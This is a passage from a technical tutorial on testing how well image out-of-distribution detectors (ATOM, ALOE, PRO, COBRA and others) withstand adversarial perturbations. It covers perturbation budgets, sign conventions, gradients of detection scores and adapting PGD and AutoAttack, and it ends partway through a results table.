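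*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), a detector from the same group as the error formula above, also trains on attacked outliers and clean inliers. It gives the classifier one extra class for outliers, so a CIFAR-10 network has eleven outputs, and the probability of the eleventh is the outlier score. Before each pass through the training data, the method draws 400,000 images from a large collection of sample outliers and ranks them by their current score. It skips the 50,000 with the lowest scores and trains on the next 100,000, which are still fairly hard to detect. PGD perturbs half of the outliers in each batch.

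ATOM worked in its developers' own tests, which attacked only outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 inliers, ATOM accepted 1.7% of clean outliers and 20.6% of attacked ones, while Outlier Exposure accepted 3.7% and 99.9%. ATOM's AUROC under attack was 88.9%, compared with 78.1% for ACET.

Two later groups re-tested ATOM at 8/255 and also attacked inliers. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD and eight outlier sets. In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 40 steps and six outlier sets. The table gives the average AUROC.

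| Inliers and year of test | Clean | Outliers attacked | Inliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 98.3% | 44.7% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 2022 | 92.5% | 72.8% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2025 | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

In the 2022 test on CIFAR-10, ATOM did worse than random guessing in all three attacked conditions. The effect of one-sided training is clearest on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where ATOM kept much of its performance when the attacker altered outliers but almost none when the attacker altered inliers. ATOM's developers had defined robustness with clean inliers and never claimed that it would resist attacks on them. The drop to 44.7% on CIFAR-10 is more damaging because it came from altered outliers, the kind of attack ATOM was built to resist. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88.9% in the original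 paper because the two tests used different outlier sets.

Two small experiments suggest why training on attacked inliers doesn't protect a detector against attacked outliers, or the reverse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained networks on points in a plane, with two square regions of inliers and two of outliers. The regions were far enough apart that a perfect detector could have withstood every allowed perturbation. A network trained only on attacked inliers still accepted some attacked outliers, and one trained only on attacked outliers still flagged some attacked inliers. Only the network trained on both classified everything correctly. In a similar experiment, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that training on attacked outliers draws the detector's boundary more tightly around the inliers, so it takes a larger perturbation to move an outlier across the boundary but a smaller one to move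 an inlier.

Chen and colleagues' other detector, ALOE, perturbs both inliers and outliers during training. When they introduced it, they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered attacks on inliers before. It has since become common for developers of robust detectors, including Azizmalayeri and colleagues and Lyons Keenan and colleagues, to attack both groups when evaluating detectors.

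### How large the budget should be

In the earlier estimate for the house number 7, a budget of 8/255 lowered the outlier score by about 0.48, more than enough to take it from 0.38 to below a threshold of 0.30. A budget of 1/255 would lower it by only about 0.06, to 0.32, and the detector would still flag the image.

A budget of 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. A colour value of 100 can change only to 99 or 101. With a budget of 8/255, it can be any whole number from 92 to 108.

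Even the smallest budget is enough to make an undefended detector fail. The ALOE paper used 1/255 by default and attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs with ten steps, which cut the AUROC of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 from 98.5% to 25.1%. A good result at 1/255 is weak evidence of robustness to larger changes. The AUROC of the ALOE method was 91.3% at 1/255, 83.3% at 2/255 and roughly 75% at 3/255 and 4/255.

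An evaluator's conclusion can also depend on which of two larger budgets they choose. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a score called OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to no known class. When both groups were attacked, its AUROC fell from 63.3% at 4/255, which is weak but better than guessing, to 41.5% at 8/255, which is worse than guessing.

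The ranking of detectors also changes with the perturbation budget, as Scionis and colleagues found for classifiers. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked only outliers, ATOM slightly outperformed their own detector at a budget of 1/255 but did worse at every larger budget they tried.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that earlier developers kept budgets small to protect their classifiers' accuracy on clean images. They favor 8/255, arguing that it leaves the images looking the same, and show examples from before and after an attack. A few example images are weak evidence about human perception, but 8/255 is also the RobustBench budget for CIFAR-10, which makes results easier to compare.

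The same budget ε is a harsher test on larger images, because the effect of an attack grows with the number of colour values, so evaluators often choose a smaller budget for them. For example, *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The safest course is to test several budgets and plot AUROC against ε, starting from the clean result at ε = 0. Readers can then see at which budgets a detector fails and judge it by the one they consider realistic.

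### Whether a perturbed image keeps its true status

All of these tests assume that a perturbed outlier is still an outlier and a perturbed inlier still an inlier. In the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues define the allowed perturbations as those that preserve an image's meaning, and therefore its status as an inlier or outlier. However, their attack searches all images within ε of the original without checking their meaning, so it satisfies the definition only if ε is small enough. With handwritten digits, for example, Mądry and colleagues found that a large ℓ2 budget could change which digit a person saw.

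The assumption can also fail before any attack if an image labelled as an outlier is actually an inlier. Lorenz and colleagues note that some outlier sets contain classes from the inlier data. One of the sets that Azizmalayeri and colleagues use with CIFAR-10 consists of bird photographs, although "bird" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They treat these photographs as difficult outliers that a detector should still flag. But if outliers are defined by their content, a bird photograph is an inlier and the detector should accept it. The test would then count that correct decision as a miss, and an attack that makes the detector accept the photograph would do no harm.

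One such set can shift an average noticeably. For a detector that used a vision transformer (a type of neural network) and a distance-based score, the AUROC on clean images was 76.0% for the birds and at least 95.2% for each of the other seven sets. When the inliers were attacked, the AUROC fell to 9.9% for the birds and to between 39.3% and 55.1% for the others. Leaving out the birds would raise the average from 95.1% to 97.8% on clean images and from 42.7% to 47.4% under attack. An evaluator should therefore remove overlapping classes before the attack, or at least report each outlier set separately.

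### Perturbing the pixels the detector receives

A budget of 8/255 refers to colour values between 0 and 1. Most networks instead receive normalized images, which are made by subtracting the dataset's mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an attack that adds 8/255 to the normalized values changes the actual colours by only 2/255, because undoing the normalization multiplies the change by 0.25. The evaluator then reports a budget four times larger than the one the attack used, and the detector looks more robust than it is.

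Pixel limits should not be applied to normalized values. If normalized values run from −2 to 2, clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 turns everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey and cuts off the brightest tones. This damages the image badly and puts it far outside the budget, so a detector that flags it is working correctly.

The attack is too strong if it doesn't clip pixels to valid colours. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are black, with a value of 0, so a real attacker can only brighten them. Without the clip, PGD can also lower them to −8/255, which a standard image file can't store. The ALOE paper rules this out by requiring every perturbed image to stay within the valid pixel range.

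Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe a correct procedure in their appendix. The images in their benchmark arrive normalized, so the attack works as follows:

1. Convert the image back to colour values between 0 and 1.
2. Run PGD on these values, with both clips after every step.
3. Normalize the final image again and pass it to the detector.

The gradient in step 2 has to account for the normalization that the network expects. The simplest way is to treat normalization as the network's first layer.

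Resizing can also distort a test, because outlier images often differ in size from the inliers. The ALOE paper shrinks photographs of textures and places to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10. Suppose an evaluator perturbs a 256-by-256-pixel photograph, and the software then averages each 8-by-8 block of pixels into one. If the 64 changes in a block are each +ε or −ε at random, they mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of ε/8. An attack that computes its gradient through the averaging step avoids this loss, because it moves all 64 pixels in the same direction.

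Some networks enlarge a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. An attack on the enlarged image can change 150,528 colour values independently, 49 times as many as the original has, and may find a perturbation that no 32-by-32 image could produce when enlarged. The evaluator should attack the image at the size the system receives and include any resizing in the gradient calculation.

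### Two meanings of "robust"

Researchers use "robust" for two abilities of a detector. In the sense used so far, a detector is robust if its decision stays the same when someone perturbs the input. In the second sense, it is robust if it flags inliers that someone has perturbed to fool the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues call the definition ambiguous and test for the second ability.

Researchers attacked classifiers without targeting the detectors, then checked whether 16 post-hoc detectors flagged the altered images. Post-hoc detectors compute a score from the outputs or internal features of an already trained classifier. The attacks included PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the classifier on 99.9% of images.

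In this test the attacked photographs count as outliers, so a high AUROC means a detector flags them. The table gives results for three of the scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data, accounting for how the features vary together. SCALE, from 2024, was the newest method in the comparison.

| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
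|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 43.6% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| SCALE | 34.5% | 81.7% | 0.2% | 57.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5% | 79.6% | 99.95% | 49.2% |

Under PGD, 11 of the 16 detectors scored below 50% on CIFAR-10, and 12 scored below 6% on ImageNet. They ranked the attacked photographs as more normal than clean ones, probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier's answer has changed, which makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class. DeepFool stops soon after the answer changes, when the classifier is still unsure, and a score based on confidence detects that uncertainty.

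Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two based on the Mahalanobis distance with partial success. Even the 99.95% result was measured against an attacker who ignored the detector, so it does not show how the detector would perform against one who tries to fool the classifier and the detector together.

Results for the Mahalanobis distance also show that one kind of robustness implies little about the other. In the ALOE paper, a detector based on this distance fell from 88.5% to 32.5% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker targeted the detector and perturbed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs by up to 1/255.

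The two goals conflict on any inlier altered to fool the classifier, such as the earlier photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog". The detector must score the image below the threshold to keep the inlier verdict, but at or above the threshold to flag the attack.

The ALOE paper and Lorenz and colleagues would draw opposite conclusions from the same measurement. Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers at 1/255 and found that their nine detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of the altered photographs, at thresholds that flag 5% of clean ones. They took the low rates as a sign that such photographs are inliers. By the standard of Lorenz and colleagues, the same rates mean that the detectors failed. The measurement can't settle whether detectors should flag these photographs, because it only shows how often they do.

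Each goal has a practical justification. Flagging the altered cat stops the system from acting on a wrong label. But flagging perturbed inliers also lets anyone who can perturb one cause a false alarm, which is the harm that the inliers-attacked condition measures. Lorenz and colleagues describe the attacked images as perturbed versions of inliers, which fits the first meaning better than the test they ran. An evaluator has to state which verdict counts as correct before attacking inliers, because that choice determines whether a flagged image is a success or an error.

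## Replacing the class loss with the detection score

To attack a detector, an evaluator keeps the PGD loop and puts the outlier score s(x) where the class loss used to be. The score has to rise for inliers and fall for outliers, so every image gets a sign y, which is +1 for an inlier and −1 for an outlier. The objective is J(x) = y · s(x), and one ℓ∞ step becomes

x ← Π( x + α · y · sign ∇s(x) ),

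where Π stands for the two clips that return the image to the perturbation budget and the valid colour range. Suppose the score has a positive slope at one colour value, so that a higher value makes the image look more anomalous. The attack raises the value by α if the image is a CIFAR-10 truck and lowers it by α if the image is a house number.

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) give the update in this form in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* and use it to test their detector, COBRA. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) put y inside the sign function in *RODEO*, which is equivalent because sign(−g) = −sign(g). Neither formula needs a class label, so the attack also works on outliers.

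The sign depends only on whether the image is actually an inlier or an outlier. An inlier that the detector already flags still gets +1, because a higher score may rank it above more outliers and lower the AUROC further.

### What a sign error does

Suppose an attacker can move each score in the earlier five-input example by 0.10, but not below 0. The table shows the result with the correct signs and with two common mistakes.

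| Attack | Truck | Cat | Bird | House number 7 | House number 3 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Correct signs | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Both signs reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 100% |
| y = +1 for every image | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 83% |

With both signs reversed, the "attack" helps the detector and AUROC rises to 100%, so an AUROC that is higher under attack than on clean data is a warning. The mistake in the last row, forgetting y, is harder to notice because all five scores rise by the same amount and keep their order, which makes the detector appear perfectly robust. A safer check is to run a few steps on each group separately and confirm that the average inlier score rises and the average outlier score falls.

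Sign errors are easy to make because papers differ on which group gets the higher score. Megyeri's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Szeged, *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, gives inliers the higher score. The RODEO paper mixes the two conventions. Mirzaei and colleagues define a distance score that is high for inliers, but their attack formula is written for a score that is high for outliers. Copying both formulas into code would reverse the attack, though the inconsistent notation doesn't show that their experiments were wrong.

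### Scores computed from a classifier's outputs

Many detectors compute their score from a classifier's logits z_1, …, z_K or softmax probabilities p_1, …, p_K. In the table below, m is the class with the largest logit, and ∇z_i is the gradient of logit i with respect to the pixels. Megyeri tests all five scores, which are signed here so that higher means more anomalous.

| Kind of score | s(x) | ∇s(x) |
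|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − p_m | −p_m Σ_i p_i (∇z_m − ∇z_i) |
| Cross-entropy to uniform | (1/K) Σ_i z_i − log Σ_i exp(z_i) | Σ_i (1/K − p_i) ∇z_i |
| Maximum logit | −z_m | −∇z_m |
| Energy | −log Σ_i exp(z_i) | −Σ_i p_i ∇z_i |
| Extra outlier class | p_(K+1) | p_(K+1) Σ_i p_i (∇z_(K+1) − ∇z_i) |

**Maximum softmax probability.** The top class can change during the attack. To get an image of the house number 7 accepted, the attacker can make the network confident in any of the ten classes, and "truck" may not be the easiest. PGD raises the probability of whichever class is currently on top, so it can miss an easier one. A stronger attack runs PGD once for each class, raising that class's probability, and keeps the image with the lowest anomaly score.

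For an inlier, the attacker wants all ten probabilities equal, which gives the highest score, 0.9. Once the top two classes are equally probable, lowering one makes the other the most probable. The steps can then alternate between the two without making much progress. A smaller step size helps.

The cross-entropy-to-uniform score measures how far the ten class probabilities are from being equal. Its gradient stays large when the network is confident. With p_m near 1, the top logit has a weight of −0.9 and each of the others has a weight of 0.1. The gradient shrinks to zero when the probabilities are equal, so an attack that starts from an outlier with equal probabilities can stall.

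Lyons Keenan and colleagues use this objective to attack all detectors that measure how uniform the softmax output is, including those that decide by the maximum softmax probability. The cross-entropy to uniform and the maximum probability are related but don't always change together. Take three classes with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Changing them to 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001 raises the cross-entropy from 1.24 to 2.78, because one probability is now tiny, while the maximum stays at 0.6. An attack can therefore improve the cross-entropy objective substantially without changing the maximum probability.

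**Maximum logit and energy.** Energy is a smooth version of the maximum logit, so it doesn't change abruptly when the top class changes. Neither score levels off when the network becomes confident. But both depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores. Adding 3 to every logit lowers both scores by 3 and leaves all probabilities unchanged, so an attack on the probabilities can miss this easy way past the detector.

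ATOM's detection score is the probability of an **extra outlier class**, K + 1. To get an outlier accepted, an attacker only has to move probability from that class to any other. Megyeri reports that Sehwag and colleagues instead picked one inlier class at random and tried to raise its probability. This makes the attack harder than necessary, because it may be unable to reach the chosen class even when it could reach another.

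### When the score saturates

The gradients of the maximum softmax probability and the extra-class probability both contain a product of probabilities, and one factor approaches zero when the network is very sure. A discriminator, a network with a single output that separates inliers from outliers, has the same problem. It computes a raw number u, here called the margin, and passes it through the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which gives a value between 0 and 1. If σ(u) is the outlier score, its gradient is

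∇s = σ(u) (1 − σ(u)) ∇u.

The factor in front of ∇u is the slope of the sigmoid.

| Margin u | Score σ(u) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 18 | rounds to 1 | 0 |

At a margin of 18, the exact score is about 0.000000015 below 1. Numbers in 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so the computer rounds the score to exactly 1. It then computes 1 − σ(u) as 0, which makes the whole gradient 0.

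An ℓ∞ PGD attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small slope doesn't by itself harm it, and a step at a margin of 10 is as long as one at a margin of 2. The attack fails when the gradient rounds to exactly zero, because sign(0) = 0 and the image stops moving. The ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its norm, so it would divide zero by zero. A random start can by chance move the margin back to where the gradient is usable.

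The remedy is to attack u instead of σ(u). Both rank images in the same order because the sigmoid always rises with u, but the gradient of u has no vanishing factor. Suppose an outlier starts with a margin u of 18, and each of ten steps can lower it by 2. The attack on u reaches −2, where the score is 0.12 and the detector would accept the image at most thresholds. The attack on σ(u) leaves the score at 1, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that PGD could not disguise the outlier.

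Rounding stalls the attack only when the output is close to 1, because computers store numbers near 0 much more finely. At a margin of −18, the slope is still about 0.000000015 and its sign is usable. The inputs that stall the attack are therefore outliers if an output of 1 means "outlier", and inliers if it means "inlier". The discriminator of ATD, the detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues developed, follows the second convention. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attack it by increasing the cross-entropy between its output and the correct answer. Replacing the score with this loss doesn't solve the problem, because the loss's slope with respect to u for an inlier is −(1 − σ(u)), which also rounds to zero at a margin of 18.

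Softmax probabilities have margins too. For the extra outlier class, the margin is

u = z_(K+1) − log Σ_(i≤K) exp(z_i),

and σ(u) is exactly p_(K+1). For the maximum softmax probability, the same formula compares z_m with all the other logits; here a higher margin means a more normal image, so the attack uses −u.

Megyeri also tests a simpler margin, the outlier logit minus the largest of the other logits. It has a usable gradient but doesn't always rank images in the same order as p_(K+1). Suppose the outlier logit is 5. If one other class has a logit of 4 and the rest are negligible, p_(K+1) is 0.73. If all ten other classes have a logit of 4, it is 0.21. The simpler margin is 1 in both cases. This margin is the right target only for a detector that flags an image whenever the outlier class has the largest logit, the rule Sehwag and colleagues used.

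All of these margins help only if the logits themselves still change with the pixels, and around some outliers they don't.

### Distances, reconstructions and anomaly maps

Some other detectors use a network's internal features h(x), a list of numbers computed before the last layer. Others compare the image x with a reconstruction of it, R(x). In the next table, G is the matrix of derivatives of h(x) with respect to the pixels, and G_R is the corresponding matrix for R(x).

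| Kind of score | s(x) | ∇s(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | min_k M_k | 2 Gᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k), for the nearest class k |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | min_k M_k − M_0 | 2 Gᵀ [C⁻¹ (h − μ_k) − C_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0)] |
| Nearest neighbour | −max_i cos(h, h_i) | −∇cos(h, h_i), for the most similar training image i |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − R(x)‖² | 2 (I − G_R)ᵀ (x − R(x)) |
| Patch-level anomaly map | max_j a_j | ∇a_j, for the highest-scoring patch j |

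**Mahalanobis distance.** The detector stores the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix C shared by all classes. It then computes

M_k = (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

for every class and uses the smallest value. For an inlier, the attacker has to get away from all the class means at once. Moving straight away from the nearest mean can lead towards another, and the score starts to fall once that one is closer. For an outlier, it is enough to approach any one mean, so the evaluator can run one attack per class. The attack also has to include C⁻¹. If the detector's code computes the distance in a separate program that doesn't track gradients, the evaluator has to rewrite that part.

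**Relative Mahalanobis distance.** This score subtracts M_0 from M_k, where M_0 is the distance to a single mean μ_0, with covariance C_0, fitted to all the inliers together. If M_k is 50 and M_0 is 40, the score is 10. A perturbation that raises both by 20 moves the features a long way but leaves the score at 10, so the attack must follow the gradient of M_k − M_0.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked this score with the cross-entropy-to-uniform objective and concede that such attacks may overestimate robustness. They didn't build a matched attack because the unmatched one already lowered AUROC greatly. That drop shows that the detector is vulnerable, but the resulting AUROC is only an upper limit, so it isn't a fair basis for ranking this score against others tested with a matched attack.

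COBRA scores an image by the highest cosine similarity between its features and those of any normal training image. Cosine similarity measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. The nearest neighbour, the training image with the highest similarity, can change after every attack step. If the evaluator looks it up only once, an attack on an inlier moves away from that image and may approach another. Looking it up again at each step avoids this.

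The lookup takes little time for a single image, but the time adds up over a long attack. In the COBRA paper, Mirzaei and colleagues report about 4 milliseconds to score one image. They run PGD for 1,000 steps from each of ten starts, or 10,000 scores per image. At that speed, the forward passes alone would take about 40 seconds per image if run one at a time.

**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder R trained on normal images compresses an image and rebuilds it. A large difference between the image and its reconstruction suggests an anomaly. The perturbed image appears twice in the formula, once directly and once as the input to R, and the gradient must include both. Suppose that the autoencoder reproduces small changes perfectly, so that G_R is the identity matrix. The reconstruction then changes by the same amount as the image, so the error stays the same and the correct gradient is 0.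 Code that treats R(x) as a constant instead gives 2(x − R(x)), and moving the image in that direction doesn't change the error.

Some detectors also run their own optimization before scoring. APAE, for example, is an autoencoder that adjusts its compressed version of the image by gradient descent at test time. The attack then has to differentiate through those adjustments, or at least recompute them at every step. If the detector adds random noise, a single gradient is only a noisy estimate.

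**Patch-level anomaly maps.** Detectors of manufacturing defects often score each small region, or patch, of an image and report the highest value. The gradient of the maximum involves only one patch. Suppose a scratched part has patch scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20. An attack that lowers only the first one by 0.10 reduces the image score by just 0.05, because the second patch is now the highest. A smooth maximum,

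τ log Σ_j exp(a_j / τ),

spreads the gradient over all the high patches; the smaller τ is, the closer it comes to the true maximum. The evaluator should use it only to guide the search and should record the score that the detector actually computes. Any blurring or resizing of the map before the maximum also belongs in the gradient.

Inliers are easier to attack here than outliers. An attacker can get a sound part flagged by raising one patch's score above the threshold, but hiding a scratch requires lowering every patch score that exceeds it.

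### Scores that perturb the input themselves

Some detectors change the image slightly before they score it. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, takes one small gradient step that makes the classifier more confident, then computes the maximum softmax probability. The step is meant to raise confidence more for inliers than for outliers.

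Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the opposite approach. Their method, PRO, looks for a nearby image on which the classifier is *less* confident, expecting outliers to lose more confidence than inliers. With scores that are high for outliers, PRO's score is

s*(x) = max over η of s(x + η),

where η is a perturbation within the detector's own small limit. PRO approximates the maximum with K sign steps and returns the highest score it meets on the way, including that of the original image. Each step has the full length of the stated limit and the listed algorithm doesn't project, so the search can go up to K times as far as the formula suggests.

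On unaltered images, PRO does better than ODIN. Chen and colleagues tested both with CIFAR-10 photographs as inliers, six outlier sets, and a classifier trained to withstand corrupted and attacked images. The best version of PRO had an average AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 91.6% for the plain maximum softmax probability and 78.8% for ODIN. Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's weakness to outliers that resemble the inliers, since ODIN's step makes the classifier more confident about those too.

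Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using PRO with adversarially trained networks. If the average cross-entropy loss on attacked inliers is below a value E, their average worst-case confidence is above exp(−E), which is about 0.61 when E = 0.5. The argument assumes that the classifier gives the true class the highest probability. It gives no such bound for outliers, and the gap between inliers and outliers on clean images is weak evidence of how PRO performs on images that have already been perturbed.

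To attack ODIN or PRO, an evaluator has to deal with the sign function inside the score. Its derivative is zero everywhere except where a slope changes sign, and there the function jumps. Between jumps, the detector adds the same perturbation to every image in a small neighbourhood. The correct gradient of the final score is therefore the gradient of the ordinary score at the image the detector ends up with:

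∇s*(x) = ∇s(x + η), with η held fixed.

Attacking s(x) at the unmodified image would compute the gradient at the wrong point. The evaluator should recompute η after every step, so an attack on PRO with K inner steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation. This gradient still does not account for the jumps, so an attack that uses only the final score, such as Square Attack, is worth adding.

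PRO's search affects the two groups differently. For an inlier, both the attacker and the detector are looking for a perturbation that raises the score. If both found the exact maximum, their budgets would simply add up: an attacker with 8/255 and a detector with 1/255 would together reach the highest score within 9/255 (setting aside the limits of the colour range). For an outlier, they work against each other. The attacker has to find

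min over δ of max over η of s(x + δ + η),

an image whose whole neighbourhood scores low. PRO could therefore make outliers harder to disguise and inliers easier to turn into false alarms, which only a test of both groups would reveal.

### Attacking the score that makes the decision

All the recipes above attack the score the detector uses to decide. Evaluations that attack something else can be very misleading, as happened with OSAD (open-set adversarial defense). OSAD combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise and an autoencoder that rebuilds the clean image. Its developers tested it by attacking the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared such an attack with one on the detection score for both OSAD and ATD, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. The detection figures match those they report for attacks on inliers alone.

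| Target of the attack | OSAD: class accuracy | OSAD: AUROC | ATD: class accuracy | ATD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 41.9% | 81.3% | 62.2% | 91.8% |
| Detection score | 77.7% | 54.4% | 84.7% | 83.7% |

The detection attack lowered OSAD's AUROC from 82.7% on clean images to close to random guessing, while the class attack lowered it by only 1.4 percentage points. If tested only with the class attack, OSAD's detection would look almost completely robust. The detection attack did far less damage to OSAD's classification accuracy than the class attack did.

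Even two detection scores from the same network can differ this much. Megyeri points out that training and testing a robust detector involves a score in three places: the attack during training, the decision at test time, and the attack during evaluation. He proposes that the detector should decide using the score that training made robust, and that the evaluator should attack outliers through whichever score the detector uses to decide.

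To test the rules, Megyeri evaluated every attack against every detection score. The network in the next table has an extra outlier class and was trained on attacked inliers and attacked outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the inlier data. The attack perturbed both groups by up to 8/255, using 20 steps from each of ten random starts. Each row is the score the attack targeted, each column is a detector, and each cell gives the AUROC.

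| Attacked score | Extra-class probability | Extra-class logit | Log-sum-exp | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 57.6% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Extra-class probability | **56.3%** | 50.4% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| Extra-class logit | 83.7% | **22.2%** | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| Log-sum-exp | 66.7% | 80.6% | **41.6%** | 39.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.6% | 77.7% | 57.1% | **28.5%** |

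Log-sum-exp is the energy score with its sign reversed. A detector that uses it has an AUROC of 86.6% on clean images and 41.6% when the attack targets the same score. When the attack targets the extra-class logit instead, AUROC rises to 94.8%, even though the attack has the correct signs and works as designed. An attack on log-sum-exp likewise raises the AUROC of the extra-class logit from 57.6% to 80.6%. Perhaps the logits tend to rise and fall together in this network. Lowering the extra-class logit of an outlier would then lower the others too, and the log-sum-exp detector treats low class logits as a sign of an outlier.

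In every column of the matrix, the matched attack (in bold) does the most damage, as it did for the three other scores that Megyeri tested on this network. The shortcut that Lyons Keenan and colleagues took, attacking the cross-entropy to uniform, would have overstated the robustness of the maximum softmax probability detector on this network. It left an AUROC of 39.1%, compared with 28.5% for the matched attack.

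Megyeri's first rule, about training and detection, is also well supported. The network in the table was trained with the extra-class probability as its outlier score, and that column has the highest worst case, 56.3%. The extra-class logit is far worse even without an attack. This matters for RODEO, which also adds an outlier class. The text of the RODEO paper describes the detection score as the logit, but a diagram shows it as the softmax probability, so anyone who tests the detector has to check which one the code uses.

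An evaluation of RATIO, another adversarially trained detector, shows that matching the detection score to the training objective can improve an existing model without retraining. RATIO trains the network towards equal class probabilities on outliers, so the matching score is the cross-entropy to uniform, but its developers used the maximum softmax probability. Megyeri attacked one of the developers' networks with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for inliers and 1.0 for outliers. Switching to the matching score raised the AUROC under the most damaging attack from 68.6% to 72.7%. The AUROC on clean images fell slightly, from 95.0% to 94.1%, so comparing the two scores only on clean images would have favoured the less robust one.

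On MNIST, a detector can fail even without an attack if it uses a different score for detection than for training. One network trained with the log-sum-exp score had an AUROC of almost 100% when it used that score for detection, but 21% when it used the cross-entropy to uniform.

Both rules have small exceptions in Megyeri's results. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with log-sum-exp, detecting with the maximum logit gave a slightly better worst-case AUROC than detecting with log-sum-exp (57% compared with 56% for the smallest network, and 63% compared with 61% for the largest), although he writes that the worst case is always best when training and detection use the same score. This exception is mild because log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum logit. When the RATIO detector used the cross-entropy to uniform, an attack on log-sum-exp was 0.03 percentage points stronger than an attack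 on the cross-entropy itself.

The second exception arises because PGD finds only approximate maxima. If it found the true maximum of y · s(x), no other objective could shift the score s further in the attacker's favor. But a different objective sometimes has a better gradient, as the margin does when a sigmoid is saturated. An evaluator can therefore search with several objectives, as long as they use the deciding score to choose which of the resulting images to keep.

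### Adapting AutoAttack

AutoAttack needs more changes than PGD because it is designed for classifiers. The main obstacle is the targeted version of the DLR loss, which one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses. This loss compares the logits of the correct class and a chosen wrong class, and it also uses the third- and fourth-largest logits so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. A detector has only a single score, and even two outputs, "inlier" and "outlier", would be too few to compute this loss.

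Developers of robust detectors have dealt with this in different ways. In the COBRA paper, Mirzaei and colleagues replace the DLR part with PGD on the anomaly score. The RODEO paper reports that DLR-based attacks could not be adapted. Leaving out DLR need not weaken the test much, because DLR keeps the gradient usable when the logits are very large, and attacking the margin of a saturated score does the same for a detector.

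The other parts of AutoAttack are easier to adapt:

- **APGD** can maximize y · s(x), or the margin, with its usual rule for the step size. If the score is a minimum or maximum over classes, a separate run for each class can take the place of the targeted attacks.
- **Square Attack** needs only the value of the score.
- **FAB** requires a threshold λ, so that it can search for the nearest image with s(x) = λ.

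The need for a threshold is a problem when measuring AUROC, because standard AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as one attack succeeds. An inlier that has just crossed the threshold λ would keep that score, although a few more steps could have raised it above the scores of many more outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoid this by running the attacks in sequence and using the result with the highest loss for each image. This adapted AutoAttack was only slightly stronger than PGD with 100 steps against their detector, ATD. With inliers and outliers both attacked at 8/255, AUROC was 68.8% under the adapted AutoAttack and 69.3% under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 54.5% and 55.3%.

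Some evaluators also run Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), by Liu and colleagues, which chooses starting points more carefully than random sampling does and divides a fixed number of iterations among the images so that more of the attacks succeed. The name is misleading here because A3 adjusts automatically to the model and test images, whereas an "adaptive attack" usually means one that a person designs for a particular defence. Running A3 on a detection score doesn't solve problems such as a changing nearest neighbour or a sign function inside the score.

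COBRA's results show how much the adaptation can matter. The table gives its AUROC with both groups attacked, at 4/255 for the first three datasets and 2/255 for the others. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and MVTecAD and VisA contain photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. PGD ran for 1,000 steps from ten starts.

| Dataset | PGD | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
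| CIFAR-10 | 62.3% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 54.8% | 50.1% |
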